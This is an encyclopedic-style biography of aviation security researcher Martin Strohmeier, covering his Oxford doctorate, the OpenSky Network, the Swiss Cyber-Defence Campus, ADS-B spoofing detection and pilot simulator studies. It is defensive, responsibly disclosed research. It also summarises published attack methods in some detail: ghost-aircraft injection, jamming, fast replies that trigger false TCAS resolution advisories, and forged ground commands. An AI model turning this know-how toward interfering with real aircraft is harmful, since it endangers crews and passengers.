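# Martin Strohmeier: from aviation security at Oxford to the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus

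## Career, institutions and present role

Martin Strohmeier is a computer security researcher who studies the radio links on which aircraft, satellites and other critical systems depend. He works as a senior scientist at the Cyber-Defence Campus, a research unit that armasuisse, the Swiss Federal Office for Defence Procurement, opened in 2019 to link government, industry and universities. Before that he spent about six years at Oxford, where he wrote a doctorate on the security of air traffic communication. During that time he also helped found the OpenSky Network, whose participants record aircraft broadcasts and share them for research. His later papers range from satellite modems and electric-car chargers to attacks on AI systems.

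### From Kaiserslautern to Oxford

Strohmeier studied engineering and economics at TU Kaiserslautern in Germany and took an MSc there. He was also a visiting researcher at Lancaster University's InfoLab21 in England and at the airline Lufthansa. In the Oxford Sparks profile *Martin Strohmeier*, he recalls these visits as the time when "my love of aviation was rekindled". He dates all of this only to before 2012, the year he came to Oxford.

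Strohmeier took a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, supervised by Ivan Martinovic, a professor in the university's Systems Security Lab. The earliest paper in his entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, dates from 2012, and Martinovic was one of the co-authors. It concerns how an attacker can get between two devices that derive a secret key from the radio signal they share. His first paper on aircraft signals followed in 2013.

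Strohmeier submitted his thesis, *Security in Next Generation Air Traffic Communication Networks* (2016), in Trinity, Oxford's summer term. Andrew Simpson and Chris Johnson examined it. In the acknowledgements he thanked the Department of Computer Science, Kellogg College, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public research funder, for funding. Strohmeier calls only Martinovic "my supervisor" and thanks Andrew Martin, another Oxford professor, for feedback, but the University of Oxford names both as supervisors in *EPSRC Doctoral Prize awarded for work on security of wireless comms* (2016).

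armasuisse is not among the funders he thanked, yet it had a part in the research almost from the start, through Vincent Lenders. Lenders worked at armasuisse and later became the first director of the Cyber-Defence Campus. He is also a co-founder of OpenSky and chairs its board, according to Applied ML Days' speaker page *Vincent Lenders*. Of the eight aviation entries that dblp holds under Strohmeier's name for the years 2013 to 2015, Lenders co-wrote seven. In 2015 the two of them, with Martinovic and two researchers from Kaiserslautern, won awards for an OpenSky paper at the Digital Avionics Systems Conference, and the University of Oxford's notice *Awards won at the 34th Digital Avionics Systems Conference (DASC)* gave Lenders's affiliation as armasuisse. So when Strohmeier changed employers some years later, he joined a colleague with whom he had been publishing since the second year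 of the doctorate.

### The move to armasuisse

In May 2016, Strohmeier won the EPSRC Doctoral Prize, a grant that universities use to keep good doctoral students in research by funding further work. His project was about drones, which were forecast at the time to outnumber conventional air traffic by orders of magnitude. He set out to study whether secure radio communication could cope with such numbers and how a controller could check that a drone is at the position it reports.

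He stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. Sched's speaker page *Dr. Martin Strohmeier*, from a 2017 conference on aviation cyber security, also lists him as a Junior Research Fellow, a fixed-term post for early-career researchers. Martinovic (2018) still listed him as a member of the Oxford lab on 7 June 2018, in the slides *Security & Privacy in a World of Safety*.

Strohmeier's biographies do not give the year he joined armasuisse. The next dated evidence is *Securing the Air-Ground Link in Aviation*, a 2020 book chapter by Strohmeier, Lenders and Martinovic that gives his address as armasuisse in Thun. This leaves a window of roughly two years. Within it, 2018 or 2019 is the better guess because he was general chair of the Campus's conference on aviation cyber security in 2019, though an outsider can also chair a conference.

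Strohmeier kept a title at Oxford. On his university web page, *Martin Strohmeier*, he describes himself as a Visiting Fellow of Kellogg College, the college of his doctorate. The newest item there dates from January 2025, and he has since stopped updating the page. TU Delft's list of journal editors, *Editorial Team*, also gives him this title but is undated, so the fellowship is certain only up to January 2025. His working connection to Oxford is easier to establish, since dblp lists at least one joint paper by Strohmeier and Martinovic for every year from 2012 to 2024.

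### What armasuisse and the Campus do

armasuisse buys equipment for the Swiss armed forces. It belongs to the Federal Department of Defence, Civil Protection and Sport (DDPS), which is the Swiss defence ministry, and its Science and Technology division does the research. That division had eight research programmes in 2024, and armasuisse's magazine *Inside S+T 01/24* (2024) is plain about whom they serve: the defence department, "in particular the Swiss Armed Forces".

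A cyberattack on RUAG, a Swiss defence company, led to the creation of the Campus. The Cyber-Defence Campus (2023) calls the attack a wake-up call. The defence minister responded with an action plan for cyber defence, which included creating the Campus. The DDPS announced in *Cyber-Defence Campus opened* (2019) that work had begun in January 2019 and that offices at the two federal technical universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH in Zurich, would open later that year. The main site is in Thun, and Strohmeier works mostly from the Zurich office.

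Staff at the Cyber-Defence Campus monitor technology and markets for early signs of new threats, carry out research with universities and companies, and train students and other specialists. The defence minister sets these tasks. The work is publicly funded, and the ministry has made cyber defence a priority and allotted more resources to it, according to the campus's *2024 Annual Report*, which doesn't give a budget. Lenders ran the unit until autumn 2025. Bernhard Tellenbach took over on 1 November, as the campus announced in *Dr Bernhard Tellenbach to be the new Head of the division Cyberdefence* (2025).

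In 2024 Strohmeier belonged to the Cyber Security team, which Roland Meier now leads. According to the Cyber-Defence Campus in *Dr Roland Meier is the new head of the Cyber Security team*, the team finds vulnerabilities, develops remedies and designs new secure systems. It also reports security gaps to the responsible offices and advises federal authorities.

Lenders introduced the Cyber-Defence Campus's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) as an account of its "public, unclassified activities", so Strohmeier may also do work there that is not published. The Campus counted over 90 scientific papers in 2024, and the Cyber-Defence Campus (2026) reports more than 50 for 2025. Its partners in 2022 included both universities where Strohmeier took degrees, the Swiss civil aviation office and the US Department of Defense.

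### Present work

Strohmeier is responsible for vulnerability research programmes into aircraft, satellites and cars, according to InfoconDB's speaker biography *Martin Strohmeier*. Vulnerability research means looking for security flaws before an attacker exploits them. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the manufacturer privately and leave time for a repair before publishing, a practice called responsible disclosure. In 2022 the Cyber-Defence Campus described him as a scientific project manager and an expert in the security of cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense or control something physical.

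The best-known result on cars is Brokenwire, an attack on the combined charging system, one of the most common standards for fast-charging electric vehicles. The car and charger must exchange control messages throughout charging. An attacker can stop the charging from a distance by interrupting these messages with electromagnetic interference. The attack requires only ordinary radio hardware and little technical knowledge, and one transmitter can disrupt a whole fleet at once.

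Brokenwire also shows why Strohmeier's own contributions need to be identified with care. The Cyber-Defence Campus named him first in its account and mentioned "research partners from Oxford University", but the paper, which appeared at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in 2023, lists Sebastian Köhler, Richard Baker, Strohmeier and Martinovic, in that order. In computer security, the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work. Strohmeier was first author of five of the eight conference papers that dblp lists for 2012 to 2016, and of two of the 36 from 2020 to the spring of 2025. By that measure, he has moved from running experiments to supervising and collaborating, as one would expect of a senior scientist, and most findings from his Campus years came from teams led by a student or junior colleague.

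Strohmeier supervised three of the twelve students whose projects Campus staff oversaw in 2022, all from ETH Zurich, and he also mentored a master's student who worked on malware detection. In his 2023 talk *Labs and Trust* at the hacker conference DEF CON, he described how the aviation programme works. Universities do research with the Campus, government and military bodies take part as users and regulators, and companies exchange knowledge and receive reports of flaws. He counted more than 60 papers over ten years, with 50 co-authors from more than 20 institutions, and over ten students working on aviation security that year. The ten years go back to 2013, well before the Campus existed, so the count includes the Oxford papers with Lenders, and Strohmeier evidently sees the two periods as a single programme.

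Sources differ on how much he has published. InfoconDB gives a total of more than 100 publications. In May 2025 dblp listed 52 conference papers, 11 journal articles and 22 preprints, many of them early versions of the same papers. But dblp is incomplete (it omits the prize-winning 2015 OpenSky paper, for example), and InfoconDB's figure may well include magazine pieces and book chapters.

The most recent dated record of Strohmeier's work is from 23 March 2026, when he presented the latest findings on the security of satellite communication in Thun, at armasuisse's annual review of two research programmes. The Cyber-Defence Campus's *Annual reporting of the research programmes Cyberspace and Cyber & Intelligence Analytics* (2026) places the talk in the "Cyberspace" programme, which Meier manages. The programme covers the self-protection of the armed forces in cyberspace, operations there,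 and secure data processing. Its projects over the previous year included work on electric vehicle charging stations and aviation communication systems, two of Strohmeier's long-standing subjects, although the Campus did not name the people who worked on them. The review is an internal event for the defence ministry, and the public account gives the topic of the talk but not the findings.

### Awards and professional service

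Besides the EPSRC prize, Strohmeier's main outside recognition is for his thesis. Each year the Council of Professors and Heads of Computing and BCS, the British Computer Society, pick the best British doctoral dissertations in computer science. His thesis was "highly commended" in BCS's *2017 competition*. According to the University of Oxford's *Martin Strohmeier's dissertation published after winning accolade*, this made it the runner-up. BCS published it alongside the winning thesis.

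The joint OpenSky paper of 2015 won conference awards for best paper in its session and in the cybersecurity track, and took third place among student papers. In 2021, a joint study of attacks on text messages between controllers and pilots won the best paper award at an Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) workshop on cyber-physical security.

The Campus gave two more awards at its fifth anniversary in December 2024, one to the Brokenwire team and the other to a paper on defending networks against floods of traffic that arrive in short pulses. These awards are weaker evidence of outside recognition, because the Campus was honouring work by its own staff and partners, and Lenders, then its director, co-wrote the second paper. Both papers had already passed review at leading conferences, which is stronger evidence of their quality.

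Strohmeier has also helped to run workshops and conferences where this research appears. In 2023 he co-chaired the first Workshop on the Security of Space and Satellite Systems (SpaceSec), held alongside NDSS in San Diego. He helped to organise the second edition and by 2025 sat on the steering committee. In 2019 he was general chair of the OpenSky workshop and co-chaired the security track of the Digital Avionics Systems Conference, where the OpenSky paper had won its awards four years earlier. In 2023 he was also a senior area chair of the first Multi-Agent Security Workshop, on the security of interacting AI agents.

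He has reviewed submissions for several large security conferences, including USENIX Security from 2022 to 2024, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in 2023 and NDSS in 2025. TU Delft lists him as co-editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Open Aviation Science* with Xavier Olive of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, under Junzi Sun of Delft.

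## Aircraft position signals and the OpenSky Network

With Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft determines its own position and broadcasts it by radio to anyone in range, whereas radar measures the position from the ground. ADS-B is cheaper and more accurate than radar, and in 2010 the US aviation regulator ordered aircraft to carry it by 2020. But it also makes controllers depend on the broadcasts being correct, which is the problem Strohmeier worked on at Oxford.

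### How ADS-B works and how an attacker can abuse it

An onboard receiver calculates the aircraft's position from the signals of navigation satellites, such as those of GPS. The transponder, a radio that aircraft already carried for answering radar, broadcasts the position in a short message on 1090 MHz. It sends position and velocity about twice a second each, and the aircraft's identity every five seconds. Ground stations and suitably equipped aircraft nearby decode the messages and display the result.

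*Bringing up OpenSky* (2014), by Schäfer, Strohmeier and colleagues, describes the message format. Of the 112 bits in a message, 24 hold the aircraft's address, 56 hold the content and 24 let the receiver detect transmission errors. The other eight describe the message type and the transponder. No part of the message proves who sent it, so a receiver treats anything in the right format as genuine.

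*OpenSky* (2015), by Strohmeier, Martinovic and colleagues, lists what an attacker with a programmable radio can do. The simplest attack is to broadcast positions for an aircraft that does not exist, known as a ghost. The attacker can give the ghost the address of a real, trusted aircraft to make it look less suspicious. Jamming one aircraft's messages makes it vanish from ADS-B, and sending substitutes while jamming them makes its track deviate from the true one. An attacker can also spoof the satellite signals an aircraft uses to find its position, sending false ones that its receiver takes for genuine. The transponder then broadcasts the wrong position even though it is working correctly.

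Strohmeier did not discover the weakness. Righter Kunkel spoke about it at DEF CON in 2009, researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology wrote about it in 2011, and hackers demonstrated working attacks in 2012.

The textbook remedy is for each aircraft to sign its messages cryptographically and for each receiver to check the signature. But an ordinary digital signature takes several hundred bits, far more than the 56 available, so engineers would need new message types or a new radio link. Somebody would also have to issue keys and distribute them to aircraft and ground stations in every country. Strohmeier, Schäfer and colleagues (2016), in *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security*, put the typical development cycle in aviation at 20 to 30 years. Cost is also an obstacle, and it led authorities to choose the old transponder link over a purpose-built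 one for ADS-B on airliners, because most airliners needed only a simple upgrade to use it.

### The doctoral thesis

In his 2016 thesis, Strohmeier therefore examined what can be done in the meantime with the transponders that aircraft already carry. He began with a threat model, a description of who might attack and by what means. People in aviation had long assumed that only armed forces could interfere with its radio links, because the equipment was expensive and only insiders had the necessary knowledge. Strohmeier argued that software-defined radios, which are general-purpose radios controlled by a program, had made this assumption obsolete. By 2016, one that could transmit cost less than $300, and the necessary knowledge was available in protocol specifications and on plane-spotting forums.

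He then considered two ways of injecting false data. In a replay attack, the attacker records messages from a real flight and plays them back later. In the other, the attacker invents an aircraft with a valid address and a believable speed and altitude. Checking the messages for implausible values detects neither attack, so in his thesis he looked at properties of the signal that are harder to fake.

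**Location verification.** The first of these properties is the time difference of arrival, the gap between the moments at which two receivers hear the same signal. Radio travels about 0.3 km per microsecond. Suppose a message puts an aircraft 30 km from receiver A and 60 km from receiver B. The signal should reach B 100 microseconds after A, because it has 30 km further to travel. If the sender is really 10 km from A and 55 km from B, the extra distance is 45 km and the signal reaches B 150 microseconds after A. The 50-microsecond discrepancy shows that the claimed position is false. Good hobbyist receivers can easily detect it, since they time signals to about 50 nanoseconds, a thousandth of the discrepancy.

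A match would prove less than a mismatch, because every point that is 30 km nearer to A than to B produces the same 100 microseconds. These points form a long curve (a hyperbola). Multilateration combines the curves from four receivers, which normally narrows the position down to a point in three dimensions. Schäfer and colleagues tried it with cheap receivers and got a median horizontal error of 166 m and a mean of 296 m, which is accurate enough to expose a crude ghost. But all four receivers must receive every signal clearly, and small timing errors cause large position errors when the receivers are badly placed. Strohmeier's lighter version divides the area into a grid, calculates in advance which time gaps each square should produce, and finds the squares that best match the measured gaps. Strohmeier and colleagues report that it beat multilateration on range, speed of detection and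 accuracy.

The strength of a real aircraft's signal falls as the aircraft flies away from the receiver, whereas the strength of a signal from a ground transmitter does not follow the distance reported in its messages. Strohmeier combined signal strength measurements with message arrival times and trained statistical classifiers on genuine flights to detect unusual signals. This method takes fewer receivers than locating the sender. In tests on simulated attackers, the researchers reported quick detection and a low false alarm rate.

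The standard requires a transponder to wait a random time between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds before it sends the next position. Strohmeier found that manufacturers had simplified this by having transponders pick from a fixed set of 16 to 81 time slots, depending on the type. Over a few hundred messages, the pattern becomes clear enough to distinguish the types. He tested this on ten days of data from November 2014, keeping the 20,932 flights with at least 200 messages. All but 19 fitted one of six main types. When 1,287 of the aircraft appeared again the following week, the method assigned them the same type 99.8% of the time.

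That is a very low error rate for recognising a type of transponder, but many aircraft share a type. The most common type accounted for 42% of flights, so an attacker who copied its rhythm would match about that share by chance. A recording played back with its original timing would presumably also keep the right pattern. The fingerprint is a simple first filter against careless attackers, but location verification is much harder to evade because it relies on physics.

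### The OpenSky Network

All of this required large numbers of real signals, which until then only a few companies and government bodies had. armasuisse, TU Kaiserslautern and Oxford started OpenSky in 2012 with three receivers, expecting to do a small measurement. In the thesis, Strohmeier thanks "Matthias, Markus and Vincent" for creating the network with him, evidently Matthias Schäfer of Kaiserslautern, Markus Fuchs of the company SeRo Systems, and Lenders. Strohmeier was second author of the paper that introduced OpenSky in 2014 and first author of the prize-winning paper a year later. He describes the network as the source of most of his data, not as a topic of the thesis, so he was one of several builders and an early heavy user. A non-profit association has run the network since 2015.

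A volunteer puts up an antenna and connects a receiver to the internet. The cheapest receiver is a USB stick made for watching television, used with free software. The receiver timestamps each message and forwards it to a central server, which stores it unaltered with the receiver's identity. Flight-tracking websites such as Flightradar24 show where aircraft are, but researchers testing a detection method need the raw messages, including faulty ones, and their precise times.

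The founders had not planned for growth. The first database ran on a single server with a one-terabyte disk. When the disk and its controller failed together, they lost all the data partway through a long experiment and had to repeat it. They later spread the data over many machines.

By 2014 the network had 11 receivers, covered 720,000 km² and captured more than 30% of Europe's commercial air traffic. By July 2020 it had over 2,000 receivers, according to *Improving Security and Privacy of Next Generation Aviation Networks*, a University of Oxford case study for Britain's national assessment of research. At the end of 2024 it had roughly 50,000 registered members, about 5,000 of whom had operated at least one receiver. By March 2026, more than 800 academic publications had used its data.

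Organisations outside security research also use OpenSky's data. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, has been adding it to its monitoring of how well air navigation services perform. In May 2020 the Bank of England used OpenSky's flight counts to gauge the economic damage of the pandemic, when its usual business surveys had become less informative. Making the data open also reduces privacy. Strohmeier showed in his thesis that unusual aircraft movements in the data reveal events such as the World Economic Forum in Davos.

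*Understanding Citizen Science* (Inauen, Lenders and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large survey of OpenSky's volunteers, which Janina Inauen ran for a master's thesis at ETH Zurich with Strohmeier among the supervisors. The survey opened in December 2024 for ten weeks, and 552 members completed the questions about themselves. About 94% of them were men, their average age was about 49, and 86% lived in Europe or North America. Helping research was one of the strongest motives, which the researchers had not expected because OpenSky has no single research goal. Members without a receiver most often gave cost as the reason, and nearly 65% did so in the regions where OpenSky's coverage is thinnest.

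The sample leans towards enthusiasts. About 45% of respondents fed data to OpenSky, compared with roughly a tenth of all members, and people who answer a researcher's questionnaire probably like research more than most. The geographic finding is firmer, and it matters for security because time differences are useful only where several receivers pick up the same aircraft's signals.

### Looking for real attacks

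Most early tests used simulated attacks on clean data. In *Scaling the Timing-Based Detection of Anomalies in Real-World Aircraft Trajectories*, Baege, Schaller and colleagues examined eight months of real OpenSky records, from July 2022 to February 2023. Strohmeier supervised the work and helped design the method. The data came to 83 terabytes, even though it was limited to one type of precise receiver in Central Europe, where the network is densest.

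Volunteers' clocks disagree with one another, so the simple check in the worked example would raise false alarms everywhere. The researchers instead calculated, for every position message that two receivers heard,

discrepancy = (t_B − t_A) − (d_B − d_A) / c

where t is the time on each receiver's clock, d is the distance from the claimed position to each receiver, and c is the speed of light. For an honest flight, this need not be zero, but it should stay nearly constant. Take the sender from before, 10 km from A and 55 km from B, and let it stand still while its imaginary aircraft flies on to a point 45 km from both receivers. The measured gap remains 150 microseconds. The expected gap falls from 100 to zero, so the discrepancy grows from 50 to 150, and a fixed clock error cannot explain that.

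The program therefore computes how much the discrepancy varies over a flight for each pair of receivers, and raises an alarm if the median is too high. It uses the median because anyone can join OpenSky, including an attacker, and a minority of faulty or malicious receivers cannot shift the median much.

Baege and colleagues found no clear evidence of widespread malicious spoofing. They found many ordinary faults: receivers with poor clocks or wrongly recorded locations, an aircraft whose equipment reported bad positions for long periods, and two aircraft using the same address at once. In one group of cases, the reported position froze for a while, and they could not rule out interference with satellite navigation.

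How reassuring this is depends on what the method would have detected, which they tested by altering about 1% of flights at random.

| Simulated attack | Detected | False alarms among unaltered flights |
|---|---|---|
| False ADS-B messages from a stationary sender | 81% (97% for flights with over 1,000 messages) | 0.08% |
| False satellite signals that turn an aircraft 20 degrees off course | 48% | about 0.01% |

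The percentages leave out flights that too few receivers picked up. If those count as misses, the first figure drops to about 73%. The method raised about 17 false alarms a day over the nine days tested, although a few of those flights had real faults. So a campaign of fake ADS-B messages over Central Europe would very probably have shown up. The absence of false satellite signals is less certain, because the method misses half of them. The first public confirmations of such attacks on airliners came in 2023 in the Middle East, outside the study's period and region.

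### What professionals believe and what pilots do

Many people in aviation doubted that these weaknesses mattered in practice. Strohmeier and colleagues wanted to know whether the doubters knew about the weaknesses and thought them harmless, or did not know about them. They ran an anonymous online survey with the help of a co-author who was an air traffic controller, recruiting through pilots' forums and the mailing lists of airlines and air traffic organisations. Of the 242 people who completed it, 32% were private pilots, 24.5% commercial pilots and 15.4% civil controllers.

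Fewer than 20% of the pilots and controllers were aware of ADS-B's shortcomings. About 60% of controllers wrongly believed that the transponder replies shown on their radar screens had built-in protection.

The survey also asked how errors on the radar screen would affect controllers, whatever the cause. Of the 31 controllers who answered, 55% thought a non-existent aircraft would cause only a minor loss of situational awareness, and 26% a major one. Controllers are used to false aircraft, since reflections and faulty transponders also produce them. They worried far more about aircraft selectively missing from the screen, which 83% expected to cause a major loss, because controllers don't look for an aircraft they don't know about. This is a weakness for the thesis, because its methods detect false messages and have nothing to examine when a message never arrives.

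The respondents volunteered, and most worked in Britain or the United States. The authors do not claim that the sample represents the profession. Some respondents complained that the scenarios lacked detail. The awareness figures are so lopsided that a better sample would probably not reverse them, but percentages from 31 controllers are rough.

Aviation professionals have a serious reply to the researchers. A German controller wrote that "there are still backup systems and cross-check possibilities". Pilots train to compare instruments and usually have several means of navigation. If two aircraft appear with the same identity, the controller calls one and assigns it a new code. If a transponder fails, older radar can still show that something is there. Strohmeier accepts in his thesis that redundancy and existing procedures still mostly protect the airspace.

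He objects that these safeguards assume that failures are accidental. Independent systems seldom fail together by chance, but an attacker can interfere with two at once. Crews learn to handle equipment that has failed, but may not suspect equipment that works normally and shows false data. The older radars that serve as a backup are also expensive, and avoiding that expense is part of the business case for ADS-B.

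Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) tested the reply in *A View from the Cockpit*. They invited 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 to fly a simulator that imitated the effects of radio attacks on three systems, none of them ADS-B. After a practice flight, each pilot flew three flights of about half an hour, with one kind of attack in each. The same experiment appears in *Measuring operational realities of security and privacy for deployed avionics*, a separate Oxford doctoral thesis, so someone other than Strohmeier probably did most of the work.

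In one flight, a false terrain alarm sounded about 500 feet above the ground on the approach to Birmingham. Twenty pilots broke off the landing, as procedure requires, and ten carried on, mostly because they were sure of their position. On later approaches, 12 switched the warning system off. Another attack shifted the radio beam that guides the descent, so that it led to a point about 2 km too far along the runway. Twenty-six pilots abandoned the first approach, on average about a mile from touchdown, and most then landed using another method. The third attack, which produced false warnings from the on-board collision avoidance system, TCAS, troubled the pilots most. Of the 30 pilots, 28 thought the attack made the aircraft less safe, and 26 turned the system down, 11 of them all the way to standby.

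Every flight ended safely, which supports the professionals. But the pilots often coped by disabling equipment designed to prevent crashes, which could matter a great deal at night in bad weather, near mountains or with little fuel. Disruption alone is also costly, and Smith and colleagues cite an official British estimate of £10,000 to £80,000 for a diversion to another airport. They also note that an attacker would need more than the $300 radio, since reaching aircraft in flight takes amplifiers and directional antennas, and a full set could cost close to $15,000.

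The simulator consisted of two gaming computers with generic controls and an A330 model, and each pilot flew without the usual colleague. Eight pilots felt heavily limited by this setup and 18 felt somewhat limited. Flying alone probably made the attacks harder to manage, but the pilots knew that the study concerned cyberattacks, which must have made them quicker to distrust an alarm than a crew on an ordinary working day. The study cannot show which of these opposing biases is larger. It does show that pilots with the same training reacted quite differently, because no checklist covered the situation. Twenty-eight pilots thought simulator training for such attacks would be valuable.

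Some authorities have moved towards the researchers' position. The University of Oxford points to a working paper of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, that recognises the need to validate ADS-B data and cites the Oxford research. However, working papers are not binding, and the university has an interest in showing that its research had an impact. Switzerland provides a more concrete example. armasuisse told the university that it now requires cybersecurity tests when the country buys air traffic surveillance systems, and that it had used software developed with Oxford to attack a new multilateration system before the Swiss air traffic control company put the system into service.

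## Collision avoidance and satellite links

The 2020 study, in which pilots turned down their collision warnings, used a simulation. Nobody had yet made a real collision avoidance unit (TCAS) produce a false instruction by radio. At the Cyber-Defence Campus, Strohmeier and his colleagues began to test such attacks on certified aircraft equipment. They also studied satellite links, which an eavesdropper can intercept with little more than a television dish.

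### The avionics laboratory

Most earlier research on aviation radio, including Strohmeier's own, relied on recorded signals, simulators or software imitations of aircraft equipment. Engineers and academic reviewers often dismissed the attacks for that reason. Strohmeier and colleagues gave "Cannot be done in a real aircraft" as a typical objection in their slides. *Building an Avionics Laboratory for Cybersecurity Testing* (Strohmeier, Granger and colleagues, 2022) describes the Campus's response, a laboratory in Thun with real aircraft electronics (avionics).

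The researchers could not borrow an aircraft, because nobody can guarantee that it will be fit to fly after a hacking test. Buying the parts was also difficult, because some manufacturers sell avionics only to customers who can prove they own an aircraft. Garmin was the only manufacturer the researchers found sympathetic. Only one certified installation company in the region agreed to take on the project.

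The laboratory combined three Garmin units: a flight management system with a cockpit display, a transponder and a TCAS unit. They had their normal antennas and exchanged data over the same kind of cable network as in an aircraft. A laptop supplied the readings that missing instruments, such as the radio altimeter, would have provided, so the units behaved as if in flight. Metal enclosures kept the test signals from reaching real aircraft.

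The researchers first tested GPS and ADS-B. False GPS signals failed at first, and the researchers could not tell why from outside the unit. In a longer simulation, the receiver accepted the false signals after about 27 minutes, after which the researchers could set its position at will. Such delays don't show up in a software imitation. They matter because an attacker on the ground would probably struggle to follow a moving aircraft for that long.

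The ADS-B attack worked without changes to the original method. A ghost aircraft flew towards the laboratory's simulated position and set off a traffic warning on the display. But the TCAS unit did not issue an instruction to climb or descend, and the researchers left an attack that would trigger one for later.

### How TCAS measures distance and warns pilots

TCAS is the last safeguard when pilots and controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It works independently of the controller. Civil aircraft that weigh at least 5,700 kg or carry more than 19 passengers must have it.

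Unlike an ADS-B receiver, TCAS measures the distance to another aircraft itself. It picks up the identity of a nearby aircraft from that aircraft's regular broadcasts and sends it a radio query. The other transponder must start its reply exactly 128 microseconds after the query arrives. TCAS times the whole exchange, subtracts the fixed delay and converts the remainder into a distance:

distance = c × (ΔT − 128 µs) / 2

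where ΔT is the time from query to reply and c is the speed of light. The division by two is there because the signal travels out and back. A reply after 228 microseconds, for example, puts the other aircraft 15 km away. Its altitude comes from the content of the reply, and a direction-finding antenna gives a rough bearing.

TCAS uses repeated measurements to calculate how soon the two aircraft will be closest. If that is less than 20 to 48 seconds away, depending on altitude, and their heights are too similar, it issues a traffic advisory, which alerts the crew without telling them what to do. At 15 to 35 seconds it can issue a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft carry TCAS, the units exchange messages so that their instructions do not conflict.

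Pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction. *Vulnerabilities in TCAS II collision warning system for civil aircraft* (Albrecht and Thäler, 2025) traces this obligation to the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen. Some modern airliners can fly the manoeuvre automatically. A false advisory is therefore much more serious than a false symbol on a display.

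### The first working attack on TCAS

The team produced its first false warnings in the laboratory in autumn 2023. *On a Collision Course*, published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024, reports the results. Giacomo Longo of the University of Genoa was the lead author, followed by Strohmeier and other colleagues.

TCAS messages carry no proof of who sent them, but until then the distance measurement had protected the system. An attacker on the ground can easily make a false aircraft look further away than the transmitter by replying late. To make it look closer, the attacker must receive the query, decode it and reply in less than 128 microseconds. Each microsecond saved brings the false aircraft about 150 m closer. In an earlier attempt by another researcher, the replies came so late that the false aircraft would have appeared hundreds of kilometres away.

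Longo and colleagues succeeded mainly through better software. Much like their predecessors, they used a commercial programmable radio and a fast desktop computer, but they wrote a program built for speed that could reply reliably after 100 microseconds. The 28 microseconds saved are enough to make a false aircraft appear right next to a real one up to 4.2 km from the transmitter.

They tested this on the laboratory's certified Garmin equipment, with the antennas inside a shielded enclosure. A camera filmed the cockpit display, and image recognition software compared the display with what the attackers had intended. In 25 runs, a false aircraft approached from 12 nautical miles away. The median error in its displayed distance was about 125 m. Traffic advisories began at roughly 1,500 m and resolution advisories at roughly 800 m. In 200 further trials, the false aircraft stayed very close,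 and a resolution advisory followed within 20 seconds.

The researchers could also influence the instruction by choosing the false aircraft's altitude. An intruder just above makes TCAS issue an instruction to descend, and one just below makes it issue an instruction to climb. They could not fake the bearing, but TCAS does not need it because it gives only vertical instructions.

Another attack in the paper needs no precise timing. Ground stations can remotely lower the sensitivity of TCAS, for example to avoid needless alarms when aircraft land on parallel runways. TCAS does not check who sent the command, so an attacker who imitates a ground station can switch off resolution advisories and leave only traffic advisories. The attack worked every time it was tested. It does not cause an emergency by itself, but it removes a protection the crew may need in one.

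In an earlier simulation, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues attacked the published code of ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, and triggered an alert in 44% of cases. The resulting change in altitude averaged 590 feet. The success rate rose to 79% at lower altitudes.

### What a real attack would need

Longo and colleagues assume a professional attacker with about $10,000 of equipment in a fixed location. The attacker would need a transmitter powerful enough to reach the aircraft and would have to know precisely where it is. The attacker's receiver would also have to pick out the target's queries from other traffic on the frequency. The laboratory tests avoided this last problem because no other device used the frequency inside the enclosure.

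The researchers calculate that an airliner at a typical cruising speed of 950 km/h covers 4.2 km in 16 seconds, which would give an attacker about an 80% chance of triggering a resolution advisory. That example does not apply to a transmitter on the ground, because airliners cruise at an altitude of around 10 km and never come within 4.2 km of it. The realistic danger is near airports, where aircraft are lower and slower and stay in range for longer. Far fewer aircraft are exposed there at any moment, but they have less height to spare.

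The problem is hard to fix completely because TCAS has to accept replies from older equipment, so an attacker could pose as an aircraft without the new protection. Longo and colleagues prefer checks that each aircraft can make by itself, such as measuring the vertical angle from which a reply arrives. A reply is false if it gives an altitude above the receiving aircraft but arrives from the ground.

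### How manufacturers and regulators responded

The researchers told manufacturers and authorities about their findings before publishing. Garmin recognised the problem as a weakness in the standard rather than in its own product, and the manufacturers who replied saw no need to act. Airbus already knew about the attack on the sensitivity setting. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency met the researchers and promised to take the findings into account. When the paper appeared, the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing had not yet acknowledged the report.

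The American response came on 21 January 2025 from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* credits all five researchers and treats the attacks as two vulnerabilities:

| Vulnerability | Severity out of 10 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| False aircraft that can trigger resolution advisories | 6.1 (medium) | None available |
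| False ground command that disables resolution advisories | 8.2 (high) | A newer transponder standard or ACAS X |

CISA added that both attacks require very specific conditions and are "unlikely to be exploited outside of a lab setting". This is reasonable for the first attack, given how many practical problems remain, but less so for the second, the false ground command. Although the advisory's text calls both attacks highly complex, the 8.2 score assumes low complexity for the false command. Longo and colleagues also believe an attacker with limited expertise could send it.

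Writing for armasuisse, Albrecht and Thäler accepted that a real attack would be difficult but warned against underestimating the risk. They recommended that organisations prepare to detect and respond to an attack. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) already covers versions of the remedy, ACAS X, alongside TCAS II as systems for use in Europe. Replacing the older units will be slow, and Longo and colleagues expect TCAS to remain in use for decades.

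### False alerts near Washington

On 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after the advisory, crews landing at Washington's Reagan National Airport received warnings about an aircraft that they could not see and that controllers did not have on radar. The alerts continued for about three hours. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026), which Strohmeier did not co-author, examines the radio conversations and 110 messages that eight aircraft automatically broadcast during their resolution advisories.

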